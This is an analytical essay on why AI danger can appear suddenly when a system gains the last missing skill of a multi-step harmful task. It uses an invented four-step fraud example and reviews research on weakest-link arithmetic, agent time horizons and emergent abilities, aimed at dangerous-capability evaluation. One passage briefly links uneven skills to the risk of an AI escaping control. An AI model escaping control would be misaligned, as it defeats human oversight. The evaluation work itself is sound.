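# Sudden jumps in AI risk when the last missing skill of a dangerous task arrives

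## The idea that one missing skill can hold back a danger

Harmful tasks usually take several skills. An AI system that lacks just one of them may be unable to complete the task at all, and anyone who judges the system by its results will then see no danger. If a later version gains the missing skill, it may complete the task straight away because it already has the others. The core claim is that one new skill can greatly increase the danger, and that the earlier lack of harm gives little sign of how close the system was to being dangerous.

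One missing skill can hold back a danger only if the task fails when any one step fails, the system is strong at every other step, and there is no easy way to get the missing step done by other means.

### A fraud that needs four skills

In an invented and much simplified fraud, the fraudster has to choose a victim, write to them convincingly, talk to them on the phone, and move the money. Suppose an AI system does three of these well but is very bad at the phone conversation. It answers too slowly and loses the thread when the victim interrupts, so the victim always hangs up. Nobody loses any money, the police have no cases, and a tester who has the system attempt the whole fraud a hundred times records a hundred failures.

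Then the developer releases a version that talks well. The developer may have built it for customer service and never thought about fraud. The system chooses victims, writes letters and moves money exactly as it did before, but most attempts now succeed.

Each of the four abilities is a *component skill*, and completing the whole fraud is *end-to-end success*. The phone conversation was the *last missing skill*, the only one the system still lacked. Until the new version came out, the system posed a *latent hazard*, a danger that does not show because at least one required skill is absent. A system with none of the four skills would also have failed all hundred attempts, so the tester could not tell from the result whether the system lacked one skill or all four.

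The fraud as described is a *conjunctive task*, meaning that it fails if any one of its steps fails. A *disjunctive task* has several routes, any of which is enough to complete it. If the fraudster can win the victim's trust by either phone or text message, a system that can write but not talk can still do that step. Most real tasks mix the two. A list of steps will make a task look more conjunctive than it is if it gives methods, such as "hold a phone conversation", instead of purposes, such as "overcome the victim's doubts". The fraudster might also make the call personally. In that case the relevant skills are those of the person and the system together, so the system was already dangerous in the fraudster's hands before it could talk.

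### Weakest links in production and in harm

Economists worked out this kind of reasoning well before anyone applied it to AI. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, took his title from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because the temperature at launch made one of them, the O-rings, malfunction. He wanted to explain, among other things, why productivity differs so much between rich and poor countries. His model is a firm whose product requires *n* tasks. A worker's skill at a task, *q*, is the share of the product's maximum value that the product keeps, on average, after that worker has performed the task. A *q* of 0.95 could describe a worker who does the job perfectly 95 percent of the time and ruins the product the other 5 percent. Expected output is

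$$E(y) = k^{\alpha}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} q_i\right) nB$$

where *k* is capital, α sets how much capital contributes, and *B* is output per worker, with one unit of capital, when every task goes perfectly. For present purposes the important part is the bracket, in which the skills multiply. One zero makes the whole product zero, however good the other workers are. Kremer gives a milder case: halve the skill at two tasks, say machine maintenance and accounting, and production falls by 75 percent.

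Multiplication also means that improving one skill adds more when the other skills are strong. Kremer uses this to explain why highly skilled workers end up in the same firms, since a firm with good people in every other post gains most from a good person in the last one. In the fraud example, if the system succeeds 90 percent of the time at each of its three good steps, raising its success rate on the phone step by ten percentage points raises the success rate of the whole fraud by about seven points (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 is 0.73). If it succeeded only 50 percent of the time at each of those three steps, the same improvement would add just over one point.

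The number of skills in a task depends partly on how the task is described. In Kremer's example, a waiter has a *q* of 0.97 if the whole job counts as one task. If the job is split into taking the order, serving and handling the bill, each part has a *q* of about 0.99, and multiplying them gives the same total. But "one missing skill" can turn out to be several, which may arrive one at a time. Phone conversation, for example, could break down into hearing, answering quickly and staying in role.

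Skills multiply to produce harm as they do to produce output, but the weak link that lowers a factory's output protects the victim in the fraud. Kremer observes that bottlenecks create high returns to the missing skills. An AI developer may have a similar incentive to add a missing skill for innocent reasons, because customers want systems that can talk. Ordinary product work can then remove a protection that nobody had identified.

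Failure may also do less harm to a fraudster than to a firm. Kremer assumes that two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one, and that a mistake in a factory wastes capital. A fraudster whose call fails can ring the next number. If calls take little money or effort and people who hang up do not report them, a system that succeeds on 2 percent of its calls could still rob many people. Weakness in one skill would then protect people only if that skill were very close to zero. Kremer's model fits better where a single failed attempt alerts the bank.

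Another difference is that a fraud that stops before the payment brings in no money, whereas Kremer mentions slightly flawed garments that still sell at half price. The unfinished fraud may still do some damage, and one argument is that such smaller harms would come first and serve as a warning. Banks and police also want the fraudster to fail and can work on whichever step is easiest to block, while nobody in Kremer's model wants the workers to fail.

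Firms in the model can sometimes work around a bottleneck. McDonald's could neither buy good enough beef in Russia nor import it, so it arranged its own production. A criminal who lacks a skill may have similar options, and any such workaround weakens the claim that the missing skill holds the danger back.

Two recent papers apply O-ring reasoning to AI, though their subject is work rather than harm. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model jobs in which the qualities of the tasks multiply together. They conclude that the usual indices of exposure to AI, which add up risk task by task, will overstate how much labour AI displaces, because the effect depends on where the bottlenecks are. A danger index built the same way would rate the fraud system three-quarters dangerous while the system could not yet defraud anyone, and would then rise only modestly when the system gained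 the last skill.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) models production as a sequence of dependent steps, in which a firm can hand AI an unbroken run of steps, called a "chain". A firm in this model may give AI a step that people do better, because doing so keeps the chain unbroken. In the fraud, the phone call comes between the writing and the handling of the money. If criminals reason as these firms do, an AI system that is only passable on the phone might be enough to remove the person from the sequence altogether.

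### Why AI systems tend to lack single skills

A person who can do the hard parts of a job can usually do the easy parts. AI systems often don't fit this pattern, and researchers call their abilities *jagged*. In the talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner, a researcher at a policy centre at Georgetown University, gives an example. Models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o answered around half of a set of PhD-level science questions but struggled to tell from a picture whether two lines crossed once or twice.

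*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores two OpenAI models on ten broad abilities, which are drawn from a standard theory of human cognition and weighted at 10 percent each. GPT-5, released in 2025, earned the full 10 percent each for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. Its total score was 57 percent, which doesn't show that it scored zero on one ability.

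*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) shows how much an average can obscure by breaking down GPT-5's working memory. The model scored 100 for text, 50 for combining different kinds of input, 25 for images and 0 for sound. The ordinary average is 43.8. The geometric mean is 1.9. It behaves like Kremer's product because it multiplies the scores before taking a root. (A score of exactly 0 would make the geometric mean 0, but the published figure is consistent with using a tiny number instead.) For a task that needs all four kinds of memory, 1.9 is a much better summary than 43.8.

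Those scores are from 2025 models, and gaps like these can close within one model generation. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a Google DeepMind paper (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), compares two successive Gemini models on two tests. On a mathematics competition where the human average was 6.24, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.25. On a set of visual puzzles where people averaged 64.2 percent, the score rose from 41 to 75 percent. The strong skill barely improved, while the weak one rose from well below the human average to above it, which is the pattern the fraud requires. The comparison is a worked example of the paper's method, and two tests are only limited evidence.

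Newer AI systems still have uneven skills. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* reports that the best AI score at reading analog clocks was 50.1 percent, compared with 90.1 percent for people, in a period when an AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Skills also vary within a single line of work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how the company's coding agents perform in its own research. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), the agents completed on their own 79 percent of assignments to monitor training runs, 35 percent of those to launch them, and 25 percent of those to write code for the systems that run finished models.

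Morris and colleagues argue that planning a biological attack or exploiting a computer system rarely depends on one narrow skill, and requires reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge together. A system with very uneven skills may therefore need people to fill its gaps, which arguably lowers the risk that it escapes control. A system whose weak skills are improving may be gaining the ability to carry out complex plans. The researchers present this as a hypothesis and call for empirical work on it. If they are right, testers concerned with tasks that require several skills at once should look hardest at a system's worst skills, even though its best ones attract most of the attention.

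A system with a jagged profile may still lack several skills, however. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which agents had six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model access, to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The expert reviewers, who had written the original papers, found some of the proposed research directions impressive but rejected both finished papers. The experimenters gave many reasons, including that the agents dropped good ideas because of poor data, spent less than half of their model-access budget, did not backtrack when a direction failed, and ignored explicit instructions. If these are separate weaknesses, fixing only one would not have produced an acceptable paper.

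Toner gives reasons to expect the unevenness to last. Developers can train a system intensively on work that a computer can check, such as mathematics and code, but much less easily on work where success takes years to judge. Some work also needs physical presence or depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. She suggests paying more attention to the order in which capabilities arrive and the time between them. If a danger requires several skills together, it stays latent during that time. One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* describes a similar pattern in office work, where progress jumps when a single bottleneck is removed.

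### Three meanings of "sudden"

Someone who calls a new danger sudden may mean that a skill improved suddenly, that success at the whole task rose suddenly, or that people suddenly noticed the danger. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others.

A component skill can improve quickly by itself, as the visual puzzle scores did between the two Gemini models. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Morris and colleagues cite some who describe abilities that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from smaller models, and others who attribute such apparent leaps to how the tests are scored.

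When one skill is missing, the end-to-end success rate rises in proportion to that skill. In the model that multiplies the skills together, the fraud's success rate is the phone skill times a constant, so if the phone skill improves gradually over three years, the success rate does too. The missing-skill argument explains why the slope is steep and why one skill affects the whole task, but it cannot explain a jump when that skill improves gradually. A jump needs another cause, such as a sudden improvement in a skill or the way people decide to use the system. Gans and Goldfarb find that decisions to automate come in discrete steps even when the machines improve smoothly. If a criminal waited until the system outperformed a hired caller and then switched over completely, the number of victims would change abruptly even though the system had improved smoothly.

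When people notice a new danger depends on what they measure and when they look. The bank in the example might learn of the new fraud from a wave of complaints months after the first thefts, and call it sudden although the skill had been improving for years. Testers can also fall behind. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Even when a published figure rises, part of the rise can have causes other than improved skill. The estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October, but according to Infobae, the company cautioned that some of the gain may come from changes in which tasks its researchers gave the agents.

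When does one missing skill prevent a danger, and when can tools, purchases or other people make up for it? In cyberattacks and biology up to late 2026, has end-to-end success jumped when the last missing skill arrived, or has it risen gradually, with smaller harms along the way? Which skills should testers track individually, how much warning would that give, and which steps should defenders guard?

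## The arithmetic of tasks in which every step must succeed

Kremer's multiplied skills give the usual way to work out the odds on a conjunctive task. If the task has *n* steps, and *p* with a subscript is the chance of succeeding at each one, then

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

This is the *product model*. The *minimum model* is simpler and takes the success rate of the weakest step as the success rate of the whole task:

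$$P = \min(p_1, \dots, p_n)$$

The product model assumes that steps are independent, meaning that passing one step doesn't change an attempt's odds at the others. This is often false in practice. Suppose nine potential fraud victims in ten believe everything and the tenth believes nothing. A fraudster then succeeds 90 percent of the time, both at each step and at the whole fraud, however many steps it has. The minimum model is right in this case because all the failures fall on the same victims. If the failures overlap only partly, but more than chance would produce, the overall success rate lies between the two models. It can fall below the product if the failures tend to fall on different victims, for instance if the people who trust letters are the ones who distrust phone calls. The lowest possible success rate is one minus the sum of the failure rates, or zero if that sum is more than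 one.

Independence matters because testers usually measure each step separately. If they measured each step only on attempts that had passed all the earlier ones, the product of the success rates would be exact even if the steps were not independent.

In both models, a failed step ends the attempt, but a system that notices the failure and can retry the step succeeds more often. If a step has a 90 percent success rate, one independent retry raises the rate to 99 percent, because both tries fail only one time in a hundred.

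### Case A: one skill is missing

A hypothetical system attempts a task with five steps. It succeeds at each of four steps 95 percent of the time and at the fifth 2 percent of the time, so it completes the task in 1.6 percent of attempts (0.95⁴ × 0.02). A later version succeeds at the fifth step 90 percent of the time and is otherwise the same. It completes the task in 73 percent of attempts, 45 times as often.

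As in the fraud, the total success rate is the last skill's success rate times a constant, so it jumps only if the last skill's rate does. The other four skills set the constant, which is 0.815 here. If they were at 70 percent each, the same improvement in the last skill would raise the total from 0.5 percent to only 22 percent.

Case A hardly depends on the independence assumption. The system cannot complete the task more often than it passes its weakest step, so the first version succeeds at most 2 percent of the time. The second version's failure rates across the steps add up to 30 percent, so it succeeds at least 70 percent of the time. Both limits hold however the failures are correlated, provided the system does as well at each step within the full task as it did when testers measured that step separately.

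### Case B: no skill is missing

One simulated network attack that testers set for AI systems has 32 steps. This example assumes a task of that length and a system that is equally good at every step.

| Task | Success rate at each step | Whole task, product model | Whole task, minimum model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, 5 steps | four at 95%, one at 2% | 1.6% | 2% |
| Case A, 5 steps | four at 95%, one at 90% | 73% | 90% |
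| Case B, 32 steps | 90% | 3% | 90% |
| Case B, 32 steps | 95% | 19% | 95% |
| Case B, 32 steps | 98% | 52% | 98% |
| Case B, 32 steps | 99% | 72% | 99% |

When the success rate at each of 32 steps rises from 95 to 98 percent, success at the whole task rises from 19 to 52 percent. The scores for single steps would show only a slight improvement in a system that was already good. The jump comes from improvement at every step, not from the arrival of one last missing skill. If the developer made one step perfect and left the other 31 at 95 percent, success at the whole task would rise only from 19 to 20 percent.

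Case B, unlike case A, depends heavily on failures at different steps being independent. If they all fell on the same attempts, the success rate for the whole task would rise only from 90 to 99 percent, which is too small a change to call a jump. Error recovery also matters much more in case B. One independent second try at every step raises the success rate per step from 90 to 99 percent and the rate for the whole task from 3 to 72 percent. But the system has to notice each mistake and be able to undo it, and some mistakes, such as a payment request that makes the bank freeze the account, can't be undone.

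### How AI agents fail on long tasks

METR rates AI agents by their *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that an agent completes at a stated success rate. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, fit a simple rule well, in which the agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. This is case B with many tiny steps. Under this rule, each agent has a half-life, equal to its 50 percent time horizon, and doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. For example, an agent that completes one-hour tasks half the time completes two-hour tasks a quarter of the time.

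The rule also predicts horizons for higher success rates. The 80 percent horizon should be about a third of the 50 percent horizon, and the 99 percent horizon about a seventieth. METR had measured horizons of 59 minutes at 50 percent and 15 minutes at 80 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, where failing any one fails the whole task, and that agents recover poorly from their mistakes. People seemed to do better. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20 percent of the 12-hour ones, compared with the roughly 6 percent that a constant rate would predict.

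Under this rule, steady progress looks like a jump on any single long task. With a one-hour half-life, an agent completes a ten-hour task about once in a thousand attempts. If the half-life then doubles four times, the success rate rises to 3, 18, 42 and then 65 percent.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, worked out the same relationship for separate steps. If the success rate per step is *p*, and a single error ruins the task, the number of steps that a model can complete with probability *s* is

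$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

If *s*, the chance of completing the whole task, is set at 50 percent, a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time can manage about 69 steps. Raising its accuracy per step to 99.5 percent doubles that to about 138.

They then tested the assumption of constant accuracy on real models. They gave the models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as words came up, which took no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models got the first step almost perfectly right, yet even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 percent on the whole task within 15 turns. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers put false answers into the record of earlier turns, and the models made more mistakes when they could see more past mistakes. Larger models had the same weakness,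 but Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering did not.

So measuring each step from a clean start can overstate how well a model will do in a long task. The size of the error depends on the model, and the reasoning models in the experiment had largely lost this weakness by 2025. In a version where models had to do all the additions in one turn with at least 80 percent accuracy, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If accuracy was the same at every step, GPT-5 made roughly one error in 9,750 steps and Claude one in 1,940, and a short test could not detect that difference. Adding numbers is much simpler than a real task, where a model has many possible actions and may be able to correct its mistakes.

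Ord has since dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted, after a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton, that agents' failure rates appear to fall as a task proceeds, though less steeply than people's. If so, agents do better on very long tasks and worse on short ones than his rule predicts. He also called the 99 percent horizons deeply uncertain, because two curves that fit the data about equally well give values that differ by a factor of twenty.

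The failure rate may fall over time because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 10 percent risk of failure per hour and the other half carry a 90 percent risk. An agent will complete 50 percent of the one-hour tasks and 41 percent of the two-hour tasks, even though it never becomes more reliable as it works. If every task had the same constant 50 percent risk per hour, it would complete only 25 percent of the two-hour tasks. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curves can't distinguish this effect of mixing tasks from a real decline in the failure rate within each task. Ord had raised this problem in a footnote in 2025.

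Repeated runs of the same task are more informative because they show how much tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. Zhao used such runs and found no evidence that the failure rate falls over the course of a task. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the results suggested that the rate rises, as one would expect if errors compound. In the newer data, the apparent rise depended on how METR had obtained the human times, and it disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The results also rest on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, and a rising rate could simply mean that longer tasks are harder for AI than their human times suggest. An average curve over many tasks is therefore a poor guide to the odds that an AI will complete a particular dangerous task, and testers will learn more by running that task.

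### Repeated attempts

A fraudster who can ring the next number after a failed call gets many attempts. If they are independent, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is

$$1-(1-P)^N$$

For the first version of the system in case A, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 81 percent. A criminal who could try that many times, cheaply and without punishment, would probably succeed before the last skill arrived, and its arrival would only raise his chance from 81 percent to near certainty. For a criminal with a single attempt, the chance would rise from 1.6 to 73 percent. Being able to try many times therefore brings the danger forward and makes the later jump smaller.

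The same arithmetic limits what testers can rule out. If a system fails a hundred attempts in a row, testers can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only success rates above about 3 percent. A system with a 1.6 percent success rate would fail all hundred attempts in about one in five such tests.

The 81 percent figure is too high if all the attempts are against one target and some targets are harder than others. Suppose one bank in ten has weak controls, and the system has a 16 percent chance per attempt there and no chance at the other nine. The average chance per attempt is still 1.6 percent, but a hundred attempts against one randomly chosen bank have only about a 10 percent chance of succeeding at least once, because nine times in ten the system has no chance at the chosen bank.

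METR's data show strong dependence of this kind. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that when the same AI system attempted the same task several times, every run succeeded or every run failed in 83 percent of cases. If the runs had been independent and the task's length had set the odds, the figure would have been about 60 percent. Missing skills may explain some of this, because an agent that lacks a necessary skill will fail a task every time, but ordinary differences in difficulty would have the same effect. A criminal can reduce this dependence by choosing a new target after each failure, which brings the odds back towards 81 percent. He can also learn from his failures, which the formula ignores.

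### The dispute over "emergent abilities"

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether AI models gain abilities suddenly as they grow. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In one of their dozens of examples, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, while those with 13 billion or more scored well above chance.

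In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the jumps came from the choice of score. The arithmetic test counted an answer as right only if every digit was right. When they gave credit for each correct digit, the models improved gradually with size. This is case B on a small scale. A model that gets each character of a ten-character answer right 70 percent of the time will get the whole answer right about 3 percent of the time. At 90 percent per character, that rises to about 35 percent.

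Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They warned that scoring long answers by exact match could make gradual gains look like emergence, and on six tasks they found that small models were already giving more probability to the right answers while their scores stayed flat. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, since jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests.

Later work supports them on that point. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and tested them on 12 sets of questions. They tracked training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On eight of the sets, the models improved from the start. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematics problems, they did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. For the exam questions,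 the probability that the models gave to the right answer showed the same threshold, so all-or-nothing scoring could not be the cause. Improvement began suddenly at the threshold, but performance then climbed gradually.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports several smooth measures changing abruptly at the same point in training. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that training runs that differ only in their random starting point can end in two groups, one with the ability and one without. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice of score explains only some of the reported jumps, and that nobody yet has a general way to tell which jumps reflect a real change inside the model.

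The dispute matters less to the missing-skill argument than it may seem. According to Nautilus, Wei has defended the original reports by arguing that in arithmetic only the right answer counts. This is a weak reply to the question of how models learn, since a model that gets more digits right is clearly learning, but a good one to the question of whether a harm will happen. When a fraud fails at any step before the payment, the victim keeps the money, so an all-or-nothing score measures that loss correctly even when it makes steady learning look sudden. Partial credit has the same fault as a danger index that adds up skills. In case A, the average score over the five steps rises only from 76 to 94 percent. Testers need the completion rate to judge the present danger and the separate step scores to see what may be coming.

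### Three explanations for a jump

Suppose a new model often completes a harmful task that the previous model almost never completed. The new model may have gained one missing skill, as in case A, or improved slightly at every step, as in case B. The test may also have changed, with different scoring, easier tasks, better tools or a larger computing budget.

A changed test is the easiest of these explanations to check. Testers can run the old model under the new conditions, and if it also does well, the new model's skills did not cause the jump. They should also look at groups of tasks separately. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that pooling easy and hard tasks can create an apparent threshold even when each group improved smoothly, and recommends checking whether a jump remains when the scoring and the prompts change.

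To distinguish one new skill from a general improvement, testers need to know where the old model's attempts stopped. In case A, nearly every attempt that reaches the fifth step fails there, while in case B with 90 percent reliability, no step stops more than about a tenth of the attempts that reach it. Testers need to divide the number of failures at each step by the number of attempts that reached it. Raw failure counts would make the early steps in case B look weak, because about half of all attempts end by the seventh step.

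A more direct method is to do the suspect step for the old model and see whether it can complete the rest. This would raise its success rate from 1.6 to 81 percent in case A, but only from 19 to 20 percent in case B with the steps at 95 percent. The method works only if the testers suspect the right step. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on a test of word meanings, and its developers suggested that the model's basic design might be to blame. Wei and colleagues recount that a much larger model later succeeded without the design change the developers had proposed.

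Results on other tasks also help distinguish a slight improvement in every step from the arrival of one skill. If every step improved slightly, long tasks should gain more than short ones. Raising the success rate per step from 95 to 98 percent raises success on an 8-step task from 66 to 85 percent, and on a 32-step task from 19 to 52 percent. If one skill arrived, the tasks that need it should improve together, whatever their length, and other tasks should hardly change. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025) use a similar test in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, where they call an ability emergent only if several tasks improve suddenly at the same time and the model has just learned an identifiable rule that those tasks share.

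One new skill can also improve every step. A model that learns to notice and repair its own mistakes will do slightly better throughout a long task, so its step scores will look like case B even though only one skill is new. Testers could detect this by removing the skill. Sinha and colleagues did something similar when they compared Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, and found that only the models with reasoning off made more errors after seeing earlier errors.

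## How skills and their combinations appear during training

The product model assumes that a system with every component skill can also use those skills together. Researchers have tested this mostly on small neural networks, because they can then choose the training data, save copies of the network during training and build tasks from known parts.

### An image model that learned blue late

*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) reports an early controlled experiment of this kind. The researchers trained diffusion models, the type of network behind many image generators, on pictures of a single shape. Each shape was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small, which makes eight combinations. The training pictures covered only four: a large red circle, and three shapes that each differed from it in one property. The researchers then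 asked the models for the other four, including a small blue triangle, which differs from every training picture in at least two properties.

To score the results, they trained three simple classifiers, one each for shape, colour and size. Each classifier gave the probability that a picture had the requested property, and the score was the product of the three probabilities.

The models learned the training combinations first, then the combinations that differed from them by one property, and the small blue triangle last. Shapes and sizes were roughly right by the fourth pass through the training data, but the pictures stayed mostly red until about the tenth. Blue appeared around the 20th pass for combinations one property away and around the 40th for the small blue triangle, whose score then rose suddenly.

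Multiplying the scores for shape, size and colour may have made the jump look sharper, since an additive score that Okawa and colleagues also plotted seemed to show smooth progress. The product is still the better measure of success here, because a small red triangle is the wrong picture even if only its colour is wrong. But multiplication doesn't explain the timing of the jump. As in case A, once shape and size are nearly certain, the product can jump only if colour does, and the separate curves show that colour stayed weak until the last stage of training.

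Unlike in case A, the models could already draw blue shapes, because large blue circles were among the training pictures. A tester who checked colour on circles would have recorded the skill as present, and multiplying the three separate success rates would have predicted success on small blue triangles long before the models could draw them. So a system can have a component skill in one setting and lack it in another.

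This gap never closed in a variant of the experiment. The researchers trained the model on pictures in which the code for "small" appeared only with triangles, and the model then drew small triangles when asked for small circles. Further training on missing combinations either failed to fix the fault or overwrote things the model had already learned.

Okawa and colleagues also offer a simple model of timing. Suppose a task needs *n* skills, and a network has a chance *p* of learning each one in any training step. The chance that it has learned all of them by step *t* is

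$$P(n) = \left(1-(1-p)^t\right)^n$$

If a network has a 5 percent chance of learning each missing skill at each step, it has an even chance of having one required skill after 14 steps, all four after 36 if four are required, and all sixteen after 62 if sixteen are required. Each fourfold increase in the number of skills adds a similar delay, so a long list of required skills delays the danger by less than its length suggests. The model assumes that networks learn skills independently, never forget them and can combine them without further training. It also treats each skill as either absent or complete, which builds the jump in any single network into the model.

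### Percolation and the sudden arrival of a skill

If the total jumps only when a component jumps, we still need to explain why a component would jump. Lubana and colleagues, whose strict definition of emergence came up earlier, offer an explanation for one kind of skill. They trained a small language model on an artificial language with a grammar and rules about which words belong together, for example that a man can walk but a telephone can't.

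The model wrote grammatical sentences after about 100 training steps. At about 1,000 steps, its accuracy at matching subjects, verbs and objects rose from almost zero to almost perfect. Soon afterwards it improved at unscrambling sentences and writing sentences around given words, two tasks that required the same rules.

Rules about descriptions, such as which things can be tall, took longer. The researchers compare learning them to *percolation*, the process by which scattered links join into a connected network. Picture every noun and every property as a dot, with a line between two dots whenever a training sentence pairs them. With few lines, the dots form many small clusters. Past a certain density, most of them join one large cluster, and the model can then infer pairs that it has never seen. If men and lawyers share some properties, others probably carry over. For random lines between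 *E* nouns and *K* properties, the threshold is a chance per pair of about

$$p_c \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{E \times K}}$$

The main experiment had ten classes of words, each with 90 nouns and 1,800 properties. By this formula, a class needs only about 400 of its 162,000 possible pairs to reach the threshold.

The theory predicts that quadrupling the number of properties doubles the training needed to reach the turning point. This held for the model's ability to choose fitting descriptions. For unscrambling sentences that contained descriptions, however, quadrupling the properties multiplied the training needed by eight, and the researchers do not explain why.

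Percolation could therefore explain why a component skill in the missing-skill argument appears suddenly. The change with descriptions was not very sudden, though. Accuracy began to climb faster at the turning point, but it then rose gradually, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of training data. It reached 30 to 35 percent, while memorised pairs alone could have given at most 20 percent, so the model was combining words it had never seen together, though it still got most of these combinations wrong.

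### The order in which language models learn

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, looked for a similar order in language models trained on ordinary text. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", capitalising a single letter or translating a word into French. They chained simple tasks into 38 composite ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", or translating "hola" into English and spelling the result backwards. They ran all 91 tasks on about 20 saved copies of each model from different points in its training. The models came from four families and had 410 million to 13 billion parameters.

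A task counted as learned at the first saved copy of the model that got more than 80 percent of the answers exactly right. Different models learned the tasks in similar orders. Across 45 pairs of models, the correlation between the orders (1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones) averaged 0.81 and never fell below 0.64, even though some of the models had very different training data. The models learned copying early, then simple changes to words, then translation, and learned harder reasoning and many of the composite tasks last.

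The agreement depends on the fixed threshold. When the researchers instead counted a task as learned once a model reached a set share of its own best score, the average correlation fell to about 0.5. They suggest that a weak model can reach that share of a low best score early without being able to do the task. Even with a fixed threshold, a stable order doesn't show that later skills depend on earlier ones, because the same tasks may simply be hard for different models.

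The composite tasks test dependence more directly. If a task requires a component skill, a model should not master the task before the skill. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged no earlier than either of its components. In 19 cases it emerged before one of them, and in 3 it emerged before both.

No system can complete a task more often than it passes its weakest required step. So in each of the 22 cases that break the rule, either the component test measured something different from what the composite task needed, the model got past the step some other way, or the measurement was too coarse.

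All three composites that appeared before either of their components involved giving a first letter. In the published examples, the simple task is to give the first letter of a phrase, "the cat went up the tree", while the composites require the first letter of a single word. A composite can also require less than its components do. A model that can produce only the start of the French word for "hello" will fail the translation test, but it can still pass a test on the first letter of the translation.

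Some exceptions may occur because models skip the steps. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work which found that language models sometimes work through a combined task in stages and sometimes produce the answer directly. Other exceptions may be noise. With a cut-off at 80 percent, a model that scored 79 percent on a component and 81 percent on the composite would count as an exception. Some of the simple tests also had only 10 or 20 questions.

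A conjunctive task still requires every one of its steps, but these results make a tester's list of those steps less trustworthy. Liu and colleagues built their composite tasks and knew every step, yet in more than a quarter of cases a tester would have wrongly concluded from a failed component test that the model could not yet do the whole task. A tester who has to guess the steps of a fraud will probably be wrong more often. Testers who want to treat a missing skill as evidence that a model cannot do a dangerous task need to test that skill in the form the task uses.

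The 54 regular cases provide little evidence about jumps. In these cases, the composite appeared no earlier than its last component, but it could have appeared at the same time, as the missing-skill argument implies, or much later. The researchers recorded the order in which abilities were learned and deliberately did not examine how sharply each one appeared.

### Combining skills as a skill of its own

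When a model learns a composite task later than all its components, it may have been missing the ability to combine them. Liu and colleagues found a sign of this when predicting learning curves. For each task, they numerically summarised the model's internal state while it did the task correctly. Tasks with similar summaries had similar learning curves, so the researchers could predict a composite's curve from the curves of these neighbouring tasks, without testing the composite during training. When the neighbours included other composites, the predictions were off by about 11 percentage points of accuracy on average. When the researchers used only simple tasks, the average error rose by 13.5 points, to about 24, and it rose for every model.

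They call this a composition bottleneck and think composites share something that simple tasks lack. Another possible explanation is that leaving out the composites gives the predictor fewer examples to learn from. The method may also be at fault, because it predicts each curve as a weighted sum of other curves, and no weighted sum will match a composite well if success at it is the product of success at its parts. Simple tasks still predicted the shape of the composite curves almost as well as the full set did. The errors were mainly in the level, as one would expect if skills multiply. A better test would compare each composite's accuracy with the product of its components' accuracies at every stage of training.

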